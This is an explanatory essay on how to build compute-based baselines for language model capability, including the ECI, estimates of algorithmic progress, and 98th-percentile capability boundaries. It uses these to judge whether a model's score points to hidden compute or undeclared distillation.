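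Counting the compute used for experiments changes a residual less than it appears from the table. If every laboratory used ten times as much compute on research as on its final run, every point on the plot and the fitted line would move right by the same distance, and no residual would change. Residuals change only because the multiple differs between laboratories. OpenAI's multiple is about 2.4 times MiniMax's, which at 9.8 points per tenfold increase in compute comes to less than 4 points of GPQA score.

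Those differences may be systematic, however. A company behind the leaders can learn which ideas work from publications, rumours and the leaders' own models, and so skip some experiments. Denain and Wu expected such companies to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu call the evidence from three companies inconclusive.

### The compute of a teacher model

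Google distilled Gemini 1.5 Flash from Gemini 1.5 Pro, so some of Flash's ability comes from compute that counts only toward Pro's total. The September 2024 versions of Flash and Pro scored 49% and 58% on GPQA Diamond.

Google has not published the compute of either model, so suppose that Flash's own training took a twentieth of Pro's. At Epoch AI's slope of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, Flash should score about 16 points below Pro. It scores 9 below, so it looks about 7 points better than expected for its compute. If Pro's compute is added to Flash's, Flash has slightly more compute than Pro and looks about 9 points worse than expected.

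Counting the teacher's training compute makes less difference when the teacher took less compute to train. According to Epoch AI, the early version of R1 that wrote training examples for V3 was built on DeepSeek-V2.5. Adding V2.5's 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴ raises V3's expected GPQA score by about 2 points and reduces its excess over the dated line from 16 points to 14.

It isn't obvious that a student's total should include all of its teacher's training compute, since the teacher may also have other students and customers. One could instead count only the compute used to generate the examples the student learned from. Generating a billion tokens with R1 takes about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP at two operations per active parameter per token, roughly a fifty-thousandth of R1's training compute. Depending on the rule, the teacher's share of the student's total ranges from dominant to negligible.

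The teacher can also come from another company. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra scores about as well as R1 and o1, but its RL used less than 1% of the pre-training compute of the Llama model it started from. For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, the share was less than 0.01%. Before RL, both trained on worked examples, many written by R1 for Nvidia's model and by OpenAI's o3-mini for Microsoft's. Analysts can drop known distilled models from a fit, but the accusations against Chinese laboratories concern undeclared distillation.

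### One model, several residuals

The choice of definition has a large effect on o1-preview. Epoch AI's 80% range for GPT-4o's compute is 1–5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a geometric midpoint of 2.2 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI puts the RL for OpenAI's early reasoning models at 1% to 30% of the base model's compute, and the table uses the top of that range. The table also assumes o1-preview writes 30 times as many tokens as an ordinary model, the figure Ord gives for Claude. The expected scores come from the dated line for September 2024.

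| What counts as compute | FLOP | Expected GPQA score | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 47% | 23 points |
| Pre-training and RL | 2.9 × 10²⁵ | 49% | 21 points |
| The same, plus experiments at OpenAI's ratio, for o1-preview only | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 59% | 11 points |
| Pre-training, RL and inference | 2.8 × 10²⁶ | 58% | 12 points |
| All of these, with experiments for o1-preview only | 2.9 × 10²⁷ | 68% | 2 points |

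The last row nearly removes the excess, but the comparison is unfair because it includes OpenAI's experiments for o1-preview while the line still counts only the final runs of the other models. If the other developers had OpenAI's ratio of experiment compute to final-run compute, the experiments would cancel out and the excess would return to 12 points. If they had MiniMax's ratio, it would be about 8.

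Counting inference is easier to defend, because the models used to fit the line wrote short answers and o1-preview did not. It removes about 10 points of the excess, more than any uncertainty in the training compute does. Moving GPT-4o's compute to either end of its range changes the excess by 3.4 points. The expected scores in the last three rows are rough, because they extend the line well past the largest model used to fit it, Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's table records no teacher for o1-preview. A teacher as large as GPT-4o would remove roughly another 3 points if its compute were added to the pre-training count.

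### Whether to keep pre-training compute

The main argument for keeping pre-training compute on the axis is that outsiders can estimate it. Developers of open models often publish the number of parameters and tokens, which are enough to estimate pre-training compute with the 6ND rule. For RL compute, outsiders have only a few estimates, and for experiments they have three companies' accounts. Adding these guesses to a well-known quantity could make the axis less accurate than leaving them out.

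There is also evidence that pre-training still predicts the final result. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this with chess, where they could afford to vary both stages. They pre-trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then used RL on chess puzzles, in 36 combinations of the two. Their law has two parts:

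score = f(pre-training loss) + g(N, D) × log₁₀(RL compute / 10²⁰ FLOP)

A model's puzzle score after RL has two parts. The first is the score it reaches after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL, which depends only on its pre-training loss. The second adds g points for every tenfold increase in RL compute, and g grows with the number of pre-training tokens. At a fixed amount of RL compute, the rank correlation between pre-training loss and puzzle score was 0.93 to 0.99 in absolute value, so the models' ranking by pre-training loss nearly determined their ranking after RL. A language model with 1 billion parameters, trained on mathematical text, showed the same pattern.

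That result holds for models that share one training recipe and the same RL compute, but laboratories differ in both. Shen and colleagues' law also implies that the best share of compute for RL rises with the budget, from about 20% for their 50-million-parameter model to 28% for their 680-million-parameter one. Counting only pre-training compute should therefore miss a larger share of the total for laboratories with more compute. The chess models are tiny, so these percentages may not apply to commercial models, but the chart for Grok 4 suggests that at least one laboratory already devotes an even larger share to RL.

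Leaving out RL would cause little error if a FLOP of RL raised capability as much as a FLOP of pre-training. Even an RL stage as large as pre-training only doubles the compute count, which adds 3 points to the expected GPQA score. Most of the error arises because the two kinds of FLOP have different effects and because RL makes longer answers useful, and adding RL to the total corrects neither problem. It helps more to fit the baseline for reasoning models to other reasoning models that testers ran with a similar amount of inference and the same test set-up. Epoch AI's 20 models from 2023 and 2024 include no reasoning models, so o1-preview's 23-point excess over them reflects the arrival of a new method more than anything particular to OpenAI.

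## 2025: one capability scale, and what a unit of it is worth in compute

The size of o1-preview's excess depends on how one counts OpenAI's compute, but every estimate of it relies on a single test, GPQA Diamond. A single test can separate only the models on the steep part of its curve. Most benchmarks also saturate within a few years of their release, some within months, so a baseline fitted to one of them soon goes out of date.

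In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined many benchmarks into one capability scale. Google DeepMind paid for the study, and most of the researchers work at Epoch AI, which uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI gives each model a single score, including newer models such as Kimi K3.

### Joining 38 benchmarks

The method comes from school testing. If two groups of pupils sit different exams, nobody can compare their marks directly. But if some pupils sit both, their results show which exam was harder, and that makes all the marks comparable. Ho, Denain and colleagues treat models as pupils and benchmarks as exams:

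score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Each model has one capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope sets how quickly the score rises as capability increases past that point.

The data were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, covering about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The researchers fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Such a scale has no natural zero or unit, so they fixed both by giving WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77, GPT-4.5 2.09 and GPT-5 2.65. The most capable models have improved by about 0.55 units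 a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67).

The fit uses neither compute nor release dates, so any relationship that later appears between capability and compute can't be a result of how the scale was built.

The ECI uses the same formula with different units. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150, according to its *Methodology*. In the paper's units, those models are 0.84 apart, or 0.68 with the later version of Sonnet, so 0.2 units equal about 5 or 6 ECI points. Epoch AI now fits the scale with a Bayesian method that also gives each model a 90% credible interval, and includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

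A common scale leaves less room to make an excess look large by choosing a convenient benchmark. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a test of writing machine-learning code, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but scores rise faster with capability on ARC-AGI. An increase from 145 to 150 on the ECI takes a model's expected score from 49% to 59% on WeirdML and from 48% to 72% on ARC-AGI, so the same lead in capability looks more than twice as large on ARC-AGI.

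### Capability against compute

To connect this scale with training compute, Ho, Denain and colleagues used a straight line:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

The constant k measures how much capability extra compute buys. Because the formula uses natural logarithms, ten times the compute adds 2.3 × k to capability. The constant b covers everything else, including better training data and better algorithms, and a rise in b counts as algorithmic progress.

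They estimated k first, from model families whose members share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. Three families had enough data, all from Meta with four models each, and their average k was 0.168. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so a line through all models would credit compute with some of the gains that came from methods. Fitting that line gave a higher k of 0.22.

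With k fixed, each model's b is its capability minus k × ln(compute). Among the most capable models at each date, leaving out distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. If b rises by that much, a developer can reach an unchanged capability with less compute, by a factor of:

e^(0.297 / 0.168) = 5.9

The central estimate is that the compute required falls sixfold each year, which means it halves every four to five months. Ho and Besiroglu's team had found a halving time of 8 months for pre-training up to 2023. However, the estimates differ across the three families.

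| Family | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly fall in compute needed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 times | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 times | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 times | 7 to 50 |

A low k makes progress look fast. If compute adds little capability, b must explain most of the improvement in models, because it is the only other term in the formula. Across the families, progress ranges from 1× (no progress) to 50×.

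Ho, Denain and colleagues could not explain Llama 3.1's low k and were suspicious of it. They believed that Meta had not distilled the smaller models. But Meta did use the 405-billion-parameter model to help post-train them, which would raise the lower end of the line and flatten it. If that is the cause, 0.12 is too low and the 20-fold estimate is too high.

Other methods give equally scattered rates. A regression of capability on compute and date together gives a 20-fold fall each year in the compute needed for a given capability, with an interval from 7 to 40. The line through all models gives about a threefold fall. A direct search for later models that matched an earlier one with less compute gives rates from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold.

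### What an excess of 0.2 units is worth

Suppose a model is 0.2 units above the line for its compute and date. Dividing 0.2 by k and taking the exponential gives how many times more compute a model on the line would need to match it at that date. Dividing 0.2 by the yearly rise in b and multiplying by 12 gives the excess in months.

| Source of k | k | Gain from ten times the compute | Compute-equivalent gap | Excess in months |
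|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 2.7 times | 9 |
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.41 | 3.0 times | 8 |
| Average | 0.168 | 0.39 | 3.3 times | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 5.3 times | 6 |

The compute-equivalent gap nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom row, even though the model is the same. The gap in months changes less, and in the opposite direction, because a low k comes with faster yearly progress.

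An excess of this size is common among American laboratories. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4. GPT-5 scored 0.14 higher with about a fifth of the training compute, so its b is between 0.33 and 0.46 higher, depending on k. That is about twice the excess in the invented example. Anthropic's two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released four months apart, differ by 0.16.

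Epoch AI allows for a factor of 3 uncertainty in its best compute estimates. On this scale, that factor equals 0.13 units if k is 0.12 and 0.22 units if k is 0.20, which is most or all of a 0.2-unit excess.

Developers may also have trained their models for the tests. To check, Ho, Denain and colleagues compared scores on benchmarks that the large laboratories report with scores on benchmarks they don't, using only tests created since 2024 so that the two groups were similarly difficult. Models scored on average 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks. Random splits of the benchmarks often gave differences nearly as large, so the result is not statistically significant. The 0.12 is also an average over all models, so one laboratory could have gained much more.

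### One number for many skills

The ECI assumes that a single number describes a model. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, its predictions match the real scores well, with an average R² of 0.81, but some of the misses follow a pattern. Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, and several do worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test of working out where a photograph was taken. Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench, and Gemini 2.0 Flash does worse on SWE-bench Verified. Ho, Denain and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on programming and Google DeepMind on images.

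By 2026 Epoch AI was also publishing separate scores for mathematics and software. In September, its *AI software progress* listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 overall but 167 in software. If a tenfold increase in compute is worth 7 to 14 ECI points, as the Llama families imply, the 6-point gap between Astra's mathematics and software scores corresponds to 3 to 8 times the compute. The same model could therefore have an excess in mathematics and none in software.

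*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an independent reconstruction from 2026, gives each model four scores instead of one, for fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (carrying out long tasks with tools) and older question-and-answer tests. Anyone claiming that a laboratory has done better than its training compute predicts would then have to say on which of the four.

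A more basic criticism is that ECI points may not represent equal increases in capability. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the modelling assumptions set these intervals, as they do for IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. If the scale is stretched at one end, a constant k has no clear meaning, because a tenfold increase in compute would add more points there than elsewhere. Comparing models that are close together on the scale reduces the problem.

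### When methods change the slope

The formula also assumes that better methods raise b without changing k. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calls an improvement scale-independent if it reduces the compute needed by the same factor for training runs of every size, and scale-dependent if the factor changes with size. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, which grew with compute in the experiment described earlier, is scale-dependent.

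Epoch AI reports that extrapolating the same experiments to 10²³ FLOP implies a total compute reduction of more than 20,000 times from the LSTM to a modern transformer. Most of it comes from two scale-dependent changes: the move to the transformer, and the move from Kaplan's split of compute to Chinchilla's. No run was larger than 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the estimate extrapolates by a factor of at least 100,000. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a University of Chicago team and also published by Epoch AI, surveys past advances and reaches a related conclusion, that the largest ones needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate.

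If a new method raises k from 0.12 to 0.20, and the old and new lines cross at 10²⁴ FLOP, the method adds nothing at 10²⁴ FLOP, 0.18 units at 10²⁵ and 0.37 units at 10²⁶. Someone who measures the gain at 10²⁶ FLOP and assumes every developer gained as much will expect about 0.18 units too much from a developer with 10²⁵ FLOP, and won't notice if that developer's model exceeds the correct baseline by about that amount. Ho, Denain and colleagues did not have enough models at different scales to find out whether k has changed.

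### Catching up and leading

Ho, Denain and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate to measure what a model's own final training run contributes. They admit that public information often doesn't show which models are distilled. OpenAI's o3, for example, may have learned partly from GPT-4.5. Including distilled models let them add Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with a k of 0.15, and lowered the central estimate only from 6× to 5× per year.

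Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued for keeping distilled models in the analysis because he was measuring catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that somebody has already reached. For this purpose, learning from an existing model is a legitimate way to save compute. Catch-up progress can be measured from a list of released models. Frontier progress, the improvement that better methods would bring the leading laboratories for a given growth in compute, is hard to measure because one would have to know how well an old method would have done with far more compute than anybody gave it.

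Scher took training compute from Epoch AI's database and capability from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which then averaged ten benchmarks. For each level of the index (5, 10, 15 and so on), he picked out every model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. A line through those models gives the yearly rate at which the compute needed to reach that level fell. The median across levels is a 16-fold reduction a year, or a halving time of 2.9 months. A weighted average, with weights he chose, is a 57-fold reduction a year, which he rounds to 60, or a halving time of two months.

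The weighted average depends heavily on the line for a score of 45, which implies that the compute needed falls 30,000-fold a year. That line rests on six models released within seven months. The first is Grok 3, which xAI trained with a great deal of compute, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with much less. Methods did not improve that much in a week. Without this level, the weighted average drops from 57 to about 25, while the median hardly moves.

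Errors in the compute figures also bias the method in one direction. Only the model with the least compute counts at each step, so a figure that is too low can set the trend, while one that is too high usually drops out. Scher ran into this problem when an early version of his analysis gave a factor of 200 a year, largely because the database had wrong entries for a couple of models.

He checked the result against two models from Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released 7.5 months later, took 7.8 × 10²³ and scored higher. That is an 11-fold reduction in training compute, or about 46-fold a year. But the newer model is a reasoning model, and it wrote about 60 million tokens on the same tests, compared with the older model's 8.5 million. Using the rough conversion between inference and training compute that Ord cites, the longer answers are equivalent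 to about 3.7 times as much training compute. Adjusting for this leaves a 3-fold reduction, or about 6-fold a year, so much of the apparent progress may be compute that moved from training to inference.

Inference costs matter a lot for a compute baseline. Scher doesn't think they matter much for his purposes, because he is interested in whether dangerous capabilities will spread, and a dangerous task can be cheap to run.

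### Replies to the 60-fold estimate

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the Rosetta Stone paper, was the post's main critic. He suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B had produced the result, since many people think their developers used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher removed both models and got 44 times for the weighted average and still 16 for the median, and Shah dropped that explanation. He still objected that the individual estimates vary too much for the method to be reliable, and that newer models are more likely to have trained for the benchmarks. He would also separate the rate of catching up with Grok or Llama from the rate of catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini. Shah agreed that 3 times a year is too low for catch-up progress.

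Scher's and Shah's forecasts ended up close together. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025 and was trained with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 some model would score 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, 20 times less than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, and Shah predicted about 3 × 10²³, or 13 times less. Judging the forecasts requires the 2025 version of the index, whose benchmarks Scher expected to change.

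Price data favor the lower end. Scher calculated that the price per token of a given capability had fallen about 82-fold a year. He cites work by Gundlach and colleagues that allows for the longer answers of newer models and finds a fall of only 5- to 10-fold a year, or about 3-fold after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that the 3-fold figure agrees almost exactly with Epoch AI's 8-month halving and with Amodei's guess of 4-fold a year. But this agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Epoch AI's figure is about pre-training, Amodei's is a chief executive's overall impression, and Gundlach and colleagues' comes from the price of using models.

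In its February 2026 review, Epoch AI settled on the figure of about 10 times a year mentioned earlier, between the Rosetta Stone paper's 6 and Scher's median of 16. The review also gives reason to doubt that algorithms alone produce this gain. At that rate, the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would mean a million-fold gain, yet their designs are not very different. The review attributes much of the gain to better training data, including data generated by other models. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the teacher's training compute.

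### What to expect of a follower

A follower should need less compute than the leaders did to reach the same score, because it can learn from their work and knows that the capability is achievable. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier on the ECI by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The table shows how much less compute a follower should need to match the leader's earlier model after each delay.

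| Yearly fall in compute needed | After 4 months | After 7 months | After 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 times (frontier, Ho, Denain and colleagues) | 1.8 times less | 2.8 times less | 8 times less |
| 16 times (catch-up, Scher's median) | 2.5 times less | 5 times less | 25 times less |
| 57 times (catch-up, Scher's weighted average) | 3.8 times less | 11 times less | 112 times less |

If a Chinese model matches a seven-month-old American model with a fifth of its compute, it is nearly twice as efficient as the frontier rate predicts but exactly as efficient as Scher's median predicts. Whether the Chinese model's efficiency needs further explanation therefore depends on which rate is used.

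The average Chinese delay of seven months is about what we would expect if Chinese laboratories had a tenth of the leaders' training compute and equally good methods. Their models should then be 0.28 to 0.46 units behind, and the leaders take six to ten months to gain that much. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The calculation is rough, because those companies' total spending is a poor guide to the size of any one training run, and other Chinese laboratories may have more compute.

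The catch-up rate is less useful in disputes about copying because Scher's trend includes distilled models, so a laboratory that secretly trains on a rival's outputs may fall exactly on it. The frontier rate leaves out known distilled models. Such a laboratory would stand out against it, but so would an honest follower that had read the leaders' papers. To tell the two apart, an analyst would need a line fitted to followers that are known not to have distilled anything.

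## 2026: the best attainable score at a given compute, task by task

Most of the baselines described so far run through the middle of the data, so roughly half of all models score above them. A laboratory whose model does so may only be better than average. Anyone who suspects that a model is too good for its compute needs to know the best score that ordinary methods can reach with that compute.

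In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Hanlin Zhang, Jikai Jin and two colleagues at Harvard and Stanford estimated the best attainable score on six benchmarks for a given training compute. They define this score, which they call the capability boundary, as the one that only 2% of models with that compute exceed. They count only the compute used to pre-train the base model, so every fine-tuned version of a base model has the same compute, even if some versions also used a lot of reinforcement learning or learned from a stronger model.

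### Why the 98th percentile

Anyone can fine-tune an open model and publish the result, and many of these models are poor. The average score at a given compute therefore depends partly on how many weak models people publish.

The highest observed score depends on how many models people tried. In the first three months of 2025, the public ranking that Zhang and colleagues used gained 197 models built on Llama 3 8B and 10 built on Llama 2 70B. Suppose the scores in both groups followed the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 8 points. On average, the best of 10 models would be 12 points above the mean and the best of 200 about 22 points above it, even though neither base model is better. The 98th percentile would be 16 points above the mean in both groups.

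A single odd model can also set the highest score. Benchmaxx-Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a fine-tuned version of a very small Meta model, scored 83% on BBH, a set of hard tasks from BIG-Bench, while the second-best model with the same base scored 36%. On the hardest MATH problems, the two scores were 48% and 8%. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the cause, but they note that a real improvement in method usually appears in several independent models, while an isolated spike may come from training on the test. This comparison doesn't depend on compute estimates, because both models share a base.

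To place the line at the 98th percentile, Zhang and colleagues penalise it much more for being too low than for being too high:

penalty = 0.98 × (score − line) for a model above the line

penalty = 0.02 × (line − score) for a model below it

Raising the line by a point saves 0.98 for each model above it and costs 0.02 for each model below it. The total penalty is lowest when there are 49 models below the line for every one above. The line itself is an S-curve in the logarithm of compute C:

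attainable score = y₀ + L × σ(a + β × log₁₀ C)

σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The curve starts at y₀ and rises by at most L, while a sets where the rise happens and β how steep it is. Since β cannot be negative, the formula assumes that more compute never lowers the attainable score. A more flexible curve fitted the data about equally well but was slightly less reliable on later models.

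### Fitting one period and checking the next

The data cover about 7,000 models. About 5,000 results come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the company Hugging Face tested open models in a uniform way until March 2025. Zhang and colleagues tested about 2,400 more models, released between April 2024 and March 2026.

They divided the leaderboard models into four periods, the first running to June 2024 and the others covering the next three quarters. They fitted the boundary to the models from one period and counted how many from the next period scored above it, using only compute levels that occur in both. If the boundary has not moved, about 2% of the newer models should be above it.

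On four of the six tasks, the share of newer models below the line was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. This result doesn't rule out a line that is far too high, because even a line above every model would miss the target by only 2 points. The other measure that Zhang and colleagues report, the average penalty, also stayed steady on these tasks, but a line that is too high adds very little to it.

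The periods are also short. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated, it falls by a factor of about 1.6 in three months. At 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, that raises the expected score by only about 2 points, a change that is easy to miss.

Some of the newly tested models came out a year after the leaderboard closed, so they provide a check over a longer period. Nearly all of them still scored below the boundary fitted to the leaderboard, with the main exceptions on mathematics. But most of these models are small. Of the 1,222 that Zhang and colleagues list by base-model family, only 97 have a base with more than 13 billion parameters, so the check covers few models of the size that laboratories argue about.

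### What is attainable at 10²⁴ FLOP

The table gives the boundary at 10²⁴ FLOP, fitted to all periods together. Fine-tuning and other post-training raised scores a lot on IFEval and MATH, and much less on the other four tasks.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score at 10²⁴ FLOP | Gain from post-training | Boundary from one period to the next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit | 82.8% | Large | Moved, mainly in the first comparison |
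| BBH | Hard tasks from BIG-Bench | 70.0% | Small | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 56.3% | Small | Stable |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest MATH problems | 53.9% | Large | Kept rising |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps about short stories | 53.5% | Small | Stable |
| GPQA | Difficult science questions | 42.4% | Small | Stable |

The boundary moved on the two tasks where post-training helps most, as one would expect when the axis counts only pre-training compute.

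On MMLU-Pro, models without post-training already score close to the best attainable for their compute, so the base model's compute determines most of the result. But across the benchmarks, a base model trained with more compute often scores lower than one trained with less, similar to the irregular curves that Lourie and colleagues found on single tasks. The scores of the best post-trained versions rise more consistently with compute, so compute is a better guide to how well a base model can score after post-training than to its raw score.

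Old tests lose this relationship between compute and the best attainable score. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, the best attainable score at a given compute had stopped rising on all six tasks by the third period, and on every task except MMLU, more compute then brought little or no gain.

### How far the mathematics boundary moved

Zhang and colleagues also fitted a formula that uses a model's size and release date instead of its compute. Its main terms are:

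logit(attainable score) = constant + s × ln(parameters) + a trend over time

The logit of a score p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which turns an S-curve into a straight line. The constant s measures how much size helps, and it may differ between early and late models.

For models with 13 billion parameters, the formula gives an attainable score of 94% on MATH Level 5 and 52% on MMLU-Pro at the end of the period the data cover. Training such a model on 15.6 trillion tokens, as many as Llama 3.1, would take 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about the same compute as the models in the previous table. The last column estimates what a model ten times larger could reach, using the fitted values of s for late models, 0.76 for MATH and 0.47 for MMLU-Pro.

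| Benchmark | At 10²⁴ FLOP, models to March 2025 | 13 billion parameters, latest models | 130 billion parameters, latest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 54% | 94% | about 99% |
| MMLU-Pro | 56% | 52% | about 76% |

The first two columns come from different formulas, so a difference of a few points between them isn't meaningful, but the 40-point difference on MATH is too large to be explained that way. A model that scored 90% on MATH Level 5 with 10²⁴ FLOP would be 36 points above the boundary for models up to March 2025, which would look like strong evidence of hidden chips or copying, but it would be unremarkable among the latest small models. The same comparison shows no rise on MMLU-Pro.

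The size coefficient is larger for MATH than for MMLU-Pro. But the best small models already answer nearly all the MATH questions, so larger ones can gain only about 5 points. On MMLU-Pro, a tenfold increase in size adds about 24 points.

The MMLU-Pro score for 13-billion-parameter models hasn't always been flat. In the same fit, it was only 15% at the start of the data. Part of the rise probably comes from additional compute, because developers have trained models of a given size on more and more text. Llama 3.1, for example, used about eight times as many tokens as Llama 2.

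### Why facts take up more room than reasoning

A model can apply one method of solving equations to any number of problems, but it has to store each unrelated fact separately. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives the founding year of an institution as an example. Knowing the likely era narrows the answer to about 500 years, but picking the right one still takes about 9 bits of information, which better training cannot reduce. Li cites earlier estimates that language models can store 2 to 4 bits of facts per parameter, which limits what a model of a given size can know.

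Li, of Pine AI, tested this with 1,400 questions in seven grades of obscurity. The easy ones are about well-known people and places, and some of the hardest are about the research fields of computer scientists with only 10 to 50 citations. In 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, the share of correct answers rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the parameter count (R² of 0.91). A straight line makes sense if a few facts appear very often and most appear rarely, as is roughly true of the web. Each increase in size then lets a model recall slightly rarer facts.

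Li then asked whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size. If knowledge improved as fast as some researchers say reasoning does, the share of correct answers at a fixed size would have risen by about 15 points a year. In 100 open models with known release dates, it rose by 1.6 points a year, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 4. The baselines in the previous sections, which shift upwards every year, would therefore be wrong for a test of pure recall.

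Total size also matters, but the 6ND rule leaves out the inactive parameters of mixture-of-experts models. Li found that the total number of parameters predicts these models' knowledge better than the active number (R² of 0.67 against 0.41). DeepSeek-V3 has 18 times as many parameters in total as active ones, so if GPQA scores depended on total size alone, it would count as having 18 times the compute. The fitted dated line rises 9.8 points per tenfold increase in compute, so V3's expected score would be about 12 points higher, which would account for most of its 16-point excess. The 12 points are an upper limit, because GPQA also tests reasoning. Still, a mixture-of-experts model can be expected to beat a compute baseline built from ordinary models on any test where knowledge helps.

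*VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite case, a very small model that reasons well. The model, from the Chinese company Sina Weibo, has 3 billion parameters. It scored 76.4% on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of 400 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 78.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2, which has 671 billion parameters. It also scored 94.3% on the 2026 AIME competition and 93.4% on IFEval, but it still trails larger models on GPQA Diamond. That gap was wider for an earlier version with 1.5 billion parameters, which scored 46.7% on GPQA, 20 to 40 points below the leading models, according to *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025). On hard mathematics, the earlier version beat all the non-reasoning models in the comparison.

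Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning with checkable answers needs only a small core of reusable skills, such as search, error correction and combining steps, whereas general knowledge needs broad coverage. Results from one model family can't establish this, and the scores are the company's own. But the idea is consistent with Li's results, and it explains why post-training moves the mathematics boundary so much. A program can check mathematical answers automatically, so developers can keep training on new problems as long as they can pay for it.

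VibeThinker-3B also shows how the boundary can help detect that a model learned from a stronger one. Even if its base model had trained on 20 trillion tokens, its pre-training would have taken only 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Its IFEval score is more than 10 points higher than the boundary's value at nearly three times that compute. From this gap alone, an analyst might correctly suspect that the model had learned from a stronger one. Xu and colleagues state that they trained it on worked solutions from "strong teacher models". They also used several stages of reinforcement learning, and the boundary can't separate the effects of the two methods.

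### How often an ordinary model crosses the line

One model in 50 is above the line by construction, whether or not its developer did anything unusual. The chance that at least one of n independent models exceeds it is:

1 − 0.98ⁿ

The chance that at least one ordinary model scores above the line is 18% among 10 models and 87% among 100, so a single crossing in 100 releases is very little evidence that a model is unusual. Testing on several benchmarks adds more chances, and an ordinary model tested on six independent benchmarks has an 11% chance of crossing at least one line. Real models and benchmarks are not independent, since many models share a base and a model that does well on one test tends to do well on others. Crossings therefore come in clusters, and several together are weaker evidence than the same number of independent crossings.

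How strongly a score above the line suggests the suspected behaviour also depends on how common that behaviour is. Suppose 2% of honest models exceed the line, and some models in a new group were secretly distilled from a rival's model. The table shows what share of the models above the line would be distilled.

| Share of all models that are secretly distilled | If all distilled models cross the line | If half of them do |
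|---|---|---|
| 1% | 34% | 20% |
| 5% | 72% | 57% |
| 20% | 93% | 86% |

If distillation is rare, most models that score above the line were not distilled, and if it is common, the analyst learns little new from a score above the line.

A stricter line would produce fewer false alarms. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 100 independent models at 5%, only about one ordinary model in 2,000 could score above the line. But in a collection of 7,000 models, only three or four would score above it across all levels of compute, which is too few to estimate where the line should be.

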